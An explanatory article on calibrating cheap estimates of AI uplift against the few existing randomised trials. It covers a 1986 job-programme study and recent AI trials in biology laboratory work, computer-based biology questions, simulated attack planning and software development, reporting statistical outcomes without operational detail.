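# Calibrating cheap estimates of AI uplift against a few randomised trials

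## Why cheap measures of uplift need checking against trials

Uplift is the change in people's performance on a task when they have access to an AI model, compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who may use the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Governments and AI companies want to measure uplift for both benefits, such as faster programming, and dangers, such as help in making a biological weapon. But trials are slow and new models come out often, so most statements about uplift rest on cheaper measures: a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), expert forecasts, users' reports of their own productivity, logs of real use, or simulations in which another model plays the user. Calibration means using the few existing trials to measure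 how far off these cheap estimates are, and then correcting them.

The meaning of "uplift" is not yet settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the word to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. In ordinary usage the word also implies an improvement, but some trials find no gain, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The neutral sense, in which uplift can be positive, zero or negative, is the useful one for calibration.

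### What randomisation secures, and what it costs

Suppose 200 people with no training as mechanics each get one hour to repair a bicycle whose gears slip. All of them may search the web, and 100 chosen at random may also ask an AI chatbot. A mechanic who does not know who had the chatbot then test-rides every bicycle. Of the 100 people with web search alone, 50 succeed, compared with 80 of the 100 with the chatbot.

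If the organisers had instead let people choose, the comparison would mean much less, because those who pick the chatbot may also be keener or handier. Write Y(1) for how a person does with the chatbot and Y(0) for how the same person does without it. That person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody can observe both terms. Comparing people who chose the chatbot with people who did not gives

observed difference = average uplift among users + (average Y(0) of users − average Y(0) of non-users).

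The part in brackets is selection bias, the advantage that users would have had even without AI. Random assignment makes it zero on average, whether it comes from traits the researchers recorded or traits they never thought of. Random assignment does not stop control participants from secretly using an AI model, or models from changing partway through a study, and *Principles and Guidelines* warns of both problems.

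Randomised trials mainly require time and people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large study with human subjects can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week. Organisers have to recruit and usually pay participants, and they need specialists to set and mark the tasks. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Of the 16 studies discussed, all but one were randomised. They ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000.

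### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

There are three common ways to turn a trial's counts into a single figure. The table applies them to the bicycle repair and to a much harder task, building a wheel from loose spokes. The numbers are invented, and each group has 100 people.

| Task | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the gears | 50 | 80 | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |
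| Build a wheel | 2 | 5 | 3 points | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Build a wheel, one success fewer without AI | 1 | 5 | 4 points | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Build a wheel, no success without AI | 0 | 5 | 5 points | infinite | infinite |

The difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without, or extra successes per hundred people. The ratio divides the rate with AI by the rate without. The odds ratio does the same with odds, meaning successes divided by failures, which for the gears gives (80/20) ÷ (50/50) = 4. The success rate without AI limits how high the ratio can go, so if half the people succeed unaided, it cannot exceed 2. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, but readers often mistake "four times the odds" for "four times as many successes", when the success rate for the gears is only 1.6 times as high with AI.

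Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the main measure for dangerous tasks because it is easy to grasp and has no units, so it can be compared across tasks. They treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model lets people do something they could not do at all without it.

When very few people in the control group succeed, one or two more successes can change the ratio greatly. If the true unaided success rate for the wheel is 1%, a control group of 100 will contain no successes about 37% of the time, one about 37% of the time and two about 18% of the time. With five successes in the AI group, the ratio would be infinite, 5 or 2.5 respectively, purely by chance. The usual 95% interval for the ratio in the third row runs from 0.6 to 42. The interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, which is easier to interpret. A control group with no successes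 also doesn't show that the task is impossible unaided, since 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. So the flag can appear on a task that unaided people sometimes manage. Dangerous tasks tend to be ones that nearly everyone fails without help, so this problem is common, and the raw counts are worth having whichever summary a study uses.

### Estimand, bias and noise

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, defined by the people, task, comparison and outcome. In the example, it is how much adding a particular chatbot to web search changes untrained people's chance of repairing slipping gears within an hour. Replacing the novices with experienced cyclists, or taking web search away from the control group, would change the estimand, perhaps by a lot. A forecaster who pictures experienced cyclists may disagree with the trial without having made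 an error, because the forecast and the trial result are estimates of different quantities.

Once the estimand is fixed, an estimate can miss it in two ways:

estimate = estimand + bias + noise.

Noise is the error that comes from who happened to take part. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using a hundred times as many people reduces it to a tenth. Bias is the error that would remain if one repeated the same study endlessly and averaged the results, and sample size has no effect on it.

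In the version where people choose for themselves, if 65% of those who pick the chatbot would have repaired the gears anyway, compared with 50% of the rest, the survey will show an uplift of about 45 points, although the true uplift is still 30. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. With 10,000 it is about 1 point, but the estimate is still about 15 points too high.

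Cheap estimates of AI uplift often use very large amounts of data. A company can analyse millions of conversations or run a benchmark thousands of times, but the resulting narrow confidence interval accounts only for random error.

### LaLonde's comparison

The idea of using a trial to check cheaper methods comes from labour economics. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) asked whether economists would have found the effect of a job programme without the experiment that had measured it.

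The programme was the National Supported Work Demonstration of the mid-1970s. It offered a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, in small crews with a counsellor, to people with very poor prospects: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. The organisation that ran it randomly assigned qualified applicants at ten sites to the programme or a control group. The experiment enrolled 6,616 people and included up to four follow-up interviews at nine-month intervals. The programme cost $9,100 for each woman on welfare and about $6,800 for each other trainee, in 1982 dollars. LaLonde studied the participants whose earnings he could trace before and after the programme. It raised the men's yearly earnings by $886 and the women's by $851, compared with the control group.

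He then put the control group aside and did what an economist without one would have done. He took comparison groups from two national sources, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey matched to Social Security records (CPS), and adjusted for the ways in which their members differed from the trainees. These are some of his results for the 297 male trainees, in dollars, with standard errors in brackets:

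| Comparison group | Men in it | Raw difference | Adjusted for age, schooling, race | Adjusted for everything observed, including earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's control group | 425 | 886 (476) | 798 (472) | 662 (506) |
| PSID, all household heads | 2,493 | −15,578 (913) | −8,067 (990) | −1,228 (896) |
| PSID, not working in spring 1975 or 1976 | 128 | 697 (760) | −509 (967) | 397 (1,103) |
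| CPS, all men | 15,992 | −8,870 (562) | −4,416 (557) | −805 (484) |
| CPS, unemployed and poor | 305 | −1,300 (590) | 224 (766) | 1,466 (984) |

The raw CPS estimate shows most clearly that bias can survive a large sample. With nearly 16,000 men, its standard error is $562, but it misses the trial's estimate by $9,756. The error arises because the CPS men were earning $13,650 a year before the programme began, while the trainees were earning about $3,070. Adjustment removes most of the error, but the estimate still has the wrong sign. The smaller groups, chosen to resemble the trainees, give estimates closer to the trial's, but these are noisy and differ from one another.

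A simple check on earnings before the programme would have exposed the −$8,870 estimate, but it would not have caught every bad one. LaLonde also used a comparison group of PSID women who were on welfare and out of work. Their earlier earnings were within about $100 of the trainees', so they passed the check, yet they produced an estimate roughly $2,100 above the experimental one. This group is itself flawed, and *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration* (Calónico and Smith, 2015) leaves it out of its reconstruction because it selects women by whether they had work in 1976, after the programme had begun to enrol. LaLonde concluded that the evaluations then available to policymakers "may contain large and unknown biases resulting from specification errors". Without the trial, there was no reliable way to tell the good estimates from the bad.

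Economists now call this design a within-study comparison. According to Calónico and Smith, the difference between the two results estimates the bias of one method applied to one dataset in one programme. It is only an estimate because the trial result is also noisy, with a 95% interval around the men's $886 that runs from about −$50 to $1,820.

### Whether better matching closes the gap

The best-known challenge came from Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba. They used each person's recorded data to estimate the probability that the person was in the programme, which is called a propensity score. They then compared each trainee with survey members who had similar scores and discarded the unmatched survey members. Dehejia and Wahba (2002) found that most survey members were poor matches for the trainees, but that the comparable few gave estimates close to the trial's. They had restricted the data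 to men with two years of recorded earnings before the programme, which left 185 of the 297 trainees. For these men, the trial's effect was $1,794, and matching gave $1,589 with the CPS and $1,869 with the PSID.

Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, reran propensity score matching and found that the estimates depended heavily on which variables went into the score and which men were in the sample. They judged matching useful but not a general solution. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had taken scores built for one sample and used them on others they did not fit. He built a new score for each sample, without looking at the outcomes, and his estimates came close to the trial's in all six combinations of trainee group and survey. For LaLonde's full sample of men, he got $880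 and $863, compared with $886 in the trial.

His own sensitivity check removes much of that reassurance. When he used other scores, the CPS estimates for LaLonde's full sample fell to −$473 and −$1,419, and he accepted that a careful researcher without a trial would not have adopted the matching result there. He defended a narrower claim, that the method works where the data are rich enough and that unstable estimates are a warning sign where they are not.

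Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, have since applied ten estimators, most of them modern, to the same data. With the CPS men, several estimates are close to $1,794. With the PSID men, the estimates range from $4 to $2,420. They also ran a placebo test, estimating the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before it could have had any. The estimates should have been zero, but every method gave a large negative number when it used survey members as the comparison. So the good CPS result looks at least partly like luck. Matching can only balance recorded characteristics, and the trainees evidently differed from the survey members in other ways too. Imbens and Xu conclude that modern methods can be highly credible when checks of this kind support them, but not otherwise.

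### Subtracting a known gap

If better adjustment cannot be relied on to remove the bias, one can try to measure it and take it off. Define the gap as the cheap estimate minus the reference trial's result for the same model and task. In the bicycle example the survey gave 45 points and the trial 30, so the gap is 15. A new chatbot appears, nobody has time for a trial, and the same kind of survey gives 50. The simplest calibration subtracts the known gap and reports 35. (A benchmark score needs a further step, because it is not in units of uplift.)

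How far to trust the 35 depends partly on how precisely a few trials can measure the gap. The invented trial had a margin of error of about 13 points either way, all of which carries over to the gap. Even if the survey's bias were the same for both chatbots, the corrected figure could lie anywhere from about 22 to 48. More trials would narrow the range, but there are usually only a few.

Using a trial to correct other estimates also depends on whether the gap is the same for another model, and LaLonde's figures show that it may not be. With the CPS comparison group and every available adjustment, the estimate for men was −$805, which was $1,691 below the trial result. An analyst who had only that trial might use it to correct the corresponding estimate for women, which was $1,041 and came from the same programme, survey and general method. The analyst would get $2,732. The women's trial gave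 $851, so the uncorrected estimate was off by only $190.

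## What the randomised uplift trials found

Researchers need a trial to measure the gap before they can subtract it from an estimate, and only a few trials of AI uplift exist. Most concern biology or programming. They differ in size, in how strictly the researchers randomised and, most of all, in what they counted as success.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on laboratory work, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five biology tasks without a teacher. About four in five were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet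 plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

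| Outcome | Succeed without AI (of 76) | Succeed with AI (of 77) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 59 | 63 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

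All six intervals include 1, so chance could explain any one of these differences. The evidence for a benefit is strongest for growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference. But attendance may have depended on which group people were assigned to, so this comparison is less protected against selection bias.

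Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce virus, so those who produced virus and also assembled the DNA had finished the core sequence. Four of the 14 people with AI who produced virus also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine without AI. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, which may be why the AI group's lead disappeared at that step, though the numbers are small enough that this could be due to chance.

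The researchers also tracked partial progress, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons overlap heavily. A statistical model of how far each person progressed gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a further model to all five tasks at once, so that the evidence on each task informs the estimates for the others. It gives a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence and 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a typical new task of this kind. The move from 0.79 to 1.32 comes from the other tasks and partial successes. This adjustment is reasonable if AI helps by roughly similar amounts across tasks, but the DNA result gives some reason to doubt that.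 Someone calibrating a cheap estimate against this trial would have to choose between 0.79 and 1.32, which give different gaps.

The trial has other weaknesses. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while it was running and the AI group got access to both, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. Four people in the control group admitted to some AI use, but excluding them does not change the conclusions.

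It is also unclear how well the participants used the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In reflections published by the research nonprofit METR, a co-author points out that such a trial measures the model and its users' skill together. More practised users, or better tools built on the same models, might produce more uplift. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

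### What nine successes can correct

The usual approximate interval for a ratio comes from the standard error of its logarithm, which depends on the four counts:

standard error = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65.

Multiplying and dividing 0.79 by e^(1.96 × 0.65) gives an interval from about 0.22 to 2.83. The interval in the table is slightly narrower because Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts. Nearly all of the standard error comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many people succeeded rather than how many took part.

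If a cheap method had estimated that these models would multiply the completion rate by 4, the trial would show that the estimate was too high, by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 18. If the estimate had been 2, the trial could not show whether to raise or lower it.

The trial can strongly correct a claim about how many more novices will succeed with AI, but it is much less informative about the multiplier. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. The researchers used pilot simulations to choose the sample size, and assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. The result comfortably rules out that difference of 21.6 points, but not the ratio of 2.1. The planning figures were wrong mainly about how hard the work is for novices, and outside forecasters made a similar mistake.

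A more precise reference estimate for the full sequence would require a much larger trial. If about 6% of people succeed in each group, estimating the ratio of success rates to within a factor of 1.5 either way takes about 730 people per group, nearly ten times as many as each group had. With a success rate of 50%, fewer than 50 per group would be enough. This is why the interval for growing cells, where more than half succeeded, is already narrow enough to rule out a doubling.

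### Biology questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Most were difficult biology questions, and the rest involved programming or designing, but not running, a long experiment. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

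The headline result is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, but that is the misreading of odds ratios described earlier. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high, or 12 points. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| Task set | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
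|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting questions) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Programming task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology (a design exercise in six parts) | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Long-Form Virology is the only one of the eight sets on which AI did not help. The organisers gave every participant the published paper containing the key method, so participants did not have to find the right source, the step where a model might have helped most. The organisers also left a required instruction out of the last part of the exercise and had to drop three of its ten marking criteria. Either way, the result shows how much the size of the uplift can depend on what the control group is given.

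On most task sets, the best model working alone scored higher than novices with AI. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the figures were 61% and 42%. The model's benchmark score would therefore have overstated what these novices achieved with it, even on the benchmark's own questions. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. Some participants had found questions from this set posted in full online, which may explain part of their advantage.

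Experts without AI scored 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 31% on the pathogen test, below novices with AI on both. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, discusses this study alongside Active Site's and calls both randomised controlled trials.

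The label that *From Protocol to Pipette* uses only partly fits the Scale AI and SecureBio study, because the organisers randomly assigned only 47 of the 57 participants, those who did the programming and design tasks. The other ten, who had no scientific background, answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with AI and without it on a fixed schedule. This design has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves. But who answered which questions with AI was not random, and ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general.

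### Why the two biology studies disagree

Both studies gave novices o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in mid-2025, so different model generations cannot explain why their results differ. Chance is not a good explanation either. Expressed as an odds ratio, Active Site's main result is 0.78 (interval about 0.2 to 3.0). The other study's odds ratio is about five times as large, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 22 for that factor.

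The studies most likely disagree because they measured different things. A person answering a question on a screen can copy a good answer from the model without understanding it. In a laboratory, they have to turn the answer into physical actions, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Hong and colleagues add that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The studies also differed in their participants, time limits and control conditions, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from what they measured.

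This matters more for calibration than the quality of either study. Imagine that a developer uses benchmark scores to estimate that a new model will multiply novices' odds of success by 4. That estimate needs almost no correction when compared with the computer-based study, but is about five times too high when compared with the laboratory trial. Both corrections could be right, one for answering questions and the other for completing laboratory work. An analyst who wants to know about laboratory work but calibrates against the computer-based study will get an estimate of uplift in answering questions instead.

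A third outcome is the quality of a written plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts planned a simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only public tools, and others wrote a plan with public tools and then revised it with the model. Experts graded each plan without knowing how it had been produced.

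Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both in writing new plans and in revising old ones. Only the radiological domain met that standard. The other three domains may still have had some uplift, since a real but smaller effect would also fail the test. In at least one domain, the effects on writing and revising went in opposite directions, so planning is not a single outcome. The researchers balanced the groups by earlier experience with language models but do not describe assigning people to them at random. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are themselves expert predictions.

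### Experienced programmers

The best-known productivity trial is METR's, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Between February and June 2025, the programmers completed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, such as fixing bugs, and were paid $150 an hour.

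The researchers randomised tasks instead of people. A developer described each task and estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

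The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Unlike Active Site's main result, this one is precise enough to show that both of the developers' estimates were too optimistic.

Fixing the list of tasks in advance was an important strength. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase by making code wordier or splitting work into smaller pieces. The weaknesses are the small number of developers and the reliance on self-reported times, although the developers also recorded their screens. Fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to experts working on large,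 familiar projects with high standards. They warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

By contrast, a trial at Google found that AI sped engineers up. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers the same complex task and estimated that three AI features reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The two trials used different tools and also estimated different effects. Google's engineers all worked on a task the researchers had set, while METR's developers worked on code they already knew well, where an assistant is less helpful.

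### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new recruits (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

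Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average of 30%. The developer submits the first six but only two of the others, because they are unwilling to do the remaining two without AI. A randomised trial on the eight submitted tasks would find an average saving of 22.5%. The randomisation is sound, but the trial measures the effect only on tasks the developer is willing to do without AI.

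Other problems arose after randomisation and can bias the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than its estimates, but cannot say by how much. Any correction based on the trial would have the same problem. If developers report saving 30% and the trial measures 4%, the 26-point gap reflects both their overoptimism and the effect of tasks missing from the trial. Subtracting the whole gap from a later self-report would probably correct too much.

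The possible remedies have drawbacks. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from picking tasks, but it might deter even more developers from taking part and would make the estimate noisier. Giving everyone the same tasks would also stop them from picking, but the tasks would be less like their ordinary work.

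### Earlier and smaller studies

The first attempts to measure uplift in biology were small and mostly concerned written plans. In 2023, a classroom exercise showed that students without scientific training could get sensitive information from chatbots, but it had no control group. RAND followed in 2024 with a randomised study of 15 teams planning a biological attack. According to Gupta and colleagues, there was no significant difference between teams with and without a language model (p = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, and with so few teams the study could have detected only a very large effect.

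In a later pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of five novices with OpenAI's o1 completed a real laboratory procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of five using only the internet (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups. The pilot helped show how to run such a trial, but it is far too small to calibrate estimates of uplift.

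### How many trials are usable

A usable reference needs random assignment, identifiable models and an effect reported with its uncertainty. Few studies meet all three conditions.

| Domain | Usable trials | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology | 1: Hong and colleagues | The ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues |
| Biology at a computer | 1, partly randomised: Zhang and colleagues | |
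| Planning an attack | 0 | RAND's 2024 study; Gupta and colleagues |
| Programming | 2: Becker and colleagues; Paradis and colleagues | The follow-up by METR |

The count leaves out trials that are not public and Anthropic's small trials of successive models, which are useful mainly for comparing one model with the next. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers in mid-2025, six were about biology. Nine had been published by then and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons.

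Even in programming, the two usable trials gave conflicting results on whether AI saves time. They differed in tools, tasks and developers, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused the conflict.

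## The cheap estimates and how far they miss

Cheap estimates of uplift fall into two kinds, which need different corrections. The first kind estimates uplift directly and includes self-reports, forecasts, comparisons of users with non-users, and time savings calculated from usage logs. These estimates are in the same units as a trial result, so an analyst can correct them by subtracting a known gap between the two.

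A benchmark score measures something else, namely how well a model answers questions with nobody using it. If a model scores 80% on a biology test and novices who use it gain 5 points in the laboratory, the difference of 75 means nothing. A score of this kind is a proxy. It may rise and fall with uplift, but trials have to show how much uplift goes with how high a score:

predicted uplift = a + b × score.

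One trial is enough for a first guess at a gap. Fitting the line takes trials of at least two models with different scores, because it has two unknowns, and checking how well it fits takes more than two. Subtraction assumes that b = 1, so that true uplift rises by one point for every point the estimate rises. The evidence below suggests that simulated users behave more like a proxy, although they seem to suit subtraction because they produce success rates, as a trial does.

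### Self-reports

When people report how much AI helps them, they know how the work went with AI but have to imagine how it would have gone without it. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their time savings by 39 percentage points, the clearest measured gap for this kind of estimate.

Later self-reports are higher, and no trial has checked them. In a survey of tech workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure, and their speed by 3. The answers were mostly consistent with one another, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies. But consistent answers can still be wrong if all respondents share a bias, and METR gives tentative reasons for doubting that the effects are so large.

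The same respondents, looking back to March 2025, estimated the change in value at 1.3 times. METR's first trial, which was running that month, found that AI slowed developers down. The trial studied different people and measured speed rather than value, so the contrast doesn't show how far off the estimate was, but it also suggests that such estimates are too high.

Beliefs also change with experience. Hong and colleagues surveyed the participants in Active Site's laboratory trial in week 2 and again in week 8. Belief that the models were helping fell among participants who had them, while belief that the models would have helped rose among those who had only the internet. A gap measured on beginners may therefore be wrong for experienced users, and a survey of people who lack access measures something different from a survey of people who have it.

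### Users compared with non-users

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't doesn't require anyone to guess how they would have done without it, but it is subject to the selection bias that made the job programme LaLonde studied look harmful. With AI, the bias is more likely to exaggerate the benefit, because early users tend to be keener or more productive to begin with.

*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends a comparison of this kind against critics. The original analysis counted scientists as adopters from the first time a detector found signs of a language model in their work. Scientists who publish more in some period have more chances of a first detection then, so adoption can appear to coincide with a productive period even if the model had no effect on output. The reply re-estimates the association in four ways that avoid this problem,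 for example by dating adoption in one year and measuring output in another. The association remained positive in all four, and the same methods showed no association in data from before ChatGPT.

This answers the objection about dates well, but it leaves much of the selection problem. Before-and-after comparisons remove lasting differences between scientists, though not changes that happen around the time of adoption, such as a new grant or a larger team. Data from before ChatGPT can't reveal bias from such changes, because nobody was then choosing whether to adopt it. Without a trial that randomises scientists' access to the models, the size of the remaining error is unknown.

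### Forecasts

Active Site's trial provides an unusually direct test of forecasting because the forecasters predicted the trial's own outcome, so their errors cannot be explained by their having pictured different people or a different task. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results were in, each predicted what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The table gives the median forecasts, with the difference and ratio those medians imply.

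| | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The full panel overestimated the uplift by about 16 percentage points, though noise in the trial means the gap could be anywhere from 8 to 25. Most of the error lies in the forecast for the AI group. The panel forecast a 12% success rate without AI, which is compatible with the trial's five successes among 76 people. Its forecast of 27% with AI is hard to reconcile with four successes among 77.

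Parry and colleagues rank the superforecasters first and the virologists last. That ranking is right for success rates but less clear for uplift. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed at all, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Yet their median forecasts imply the smallest multiplier, which is also the closest to the trial's. The trial is too imprecise to show that any group was wrong about the multiplier, although it does count against the difference in success rates that each group forecast. The groups were also small, and none of the comparisons between them reached statistical significance, but the ranking held in more than three-quarters of random resamples of the forecasts.

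An analyst correcting a later forecast would therefore subtract about 16 points if it came from a mixed panel but only about 9 if it came from superforecasters, though each figure is based on a single trial.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Most lowered their forecasts for future trials. The median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The forecasters had in effect calibrated themselves against the result, but they may have overcorrected. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%. Even if the true rate were 7%, the success rate in a group of 77 people could easily fall anywhere from about 3% to 13% by chance. The narrow range reflects agreement among forecasters who had seen one another's answers,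 and is weak evidence of how certain each of them was.

The survey's respondents also estimated how uplift in the laboratory would affect the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After learning the result, 26 respondents lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%. By their estimates, a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk, so an error in estimated uplift would produce a proportionally smaller error in estimated risk.

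### Time saved, estimated from usage logs

Records of real use show what people did with AI but not how long it would have taken without. The usual solution is to have a language model read each conversation and guess:

time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ guessed time without AI).

Anthropic applied this method to 100,000 conversations with its model Claude in 2025. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have taken people about an hour and a half on average, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

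To check the guesses, Anthropic gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their working time. Claude's estimates correlated with the recorded times at 0.46 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude guessed too long for short tasks, too short for long ones and too long overall. This check covered only task lengths in one occupation and did not measure uplift. Errors in task length can greatly change the estimated saving. If the guessed time without AI is twice the true one, a real saving of 60% will appear as 80%. The conversations also leave out the time people spend afterwards checking and reworking what Claude produced.

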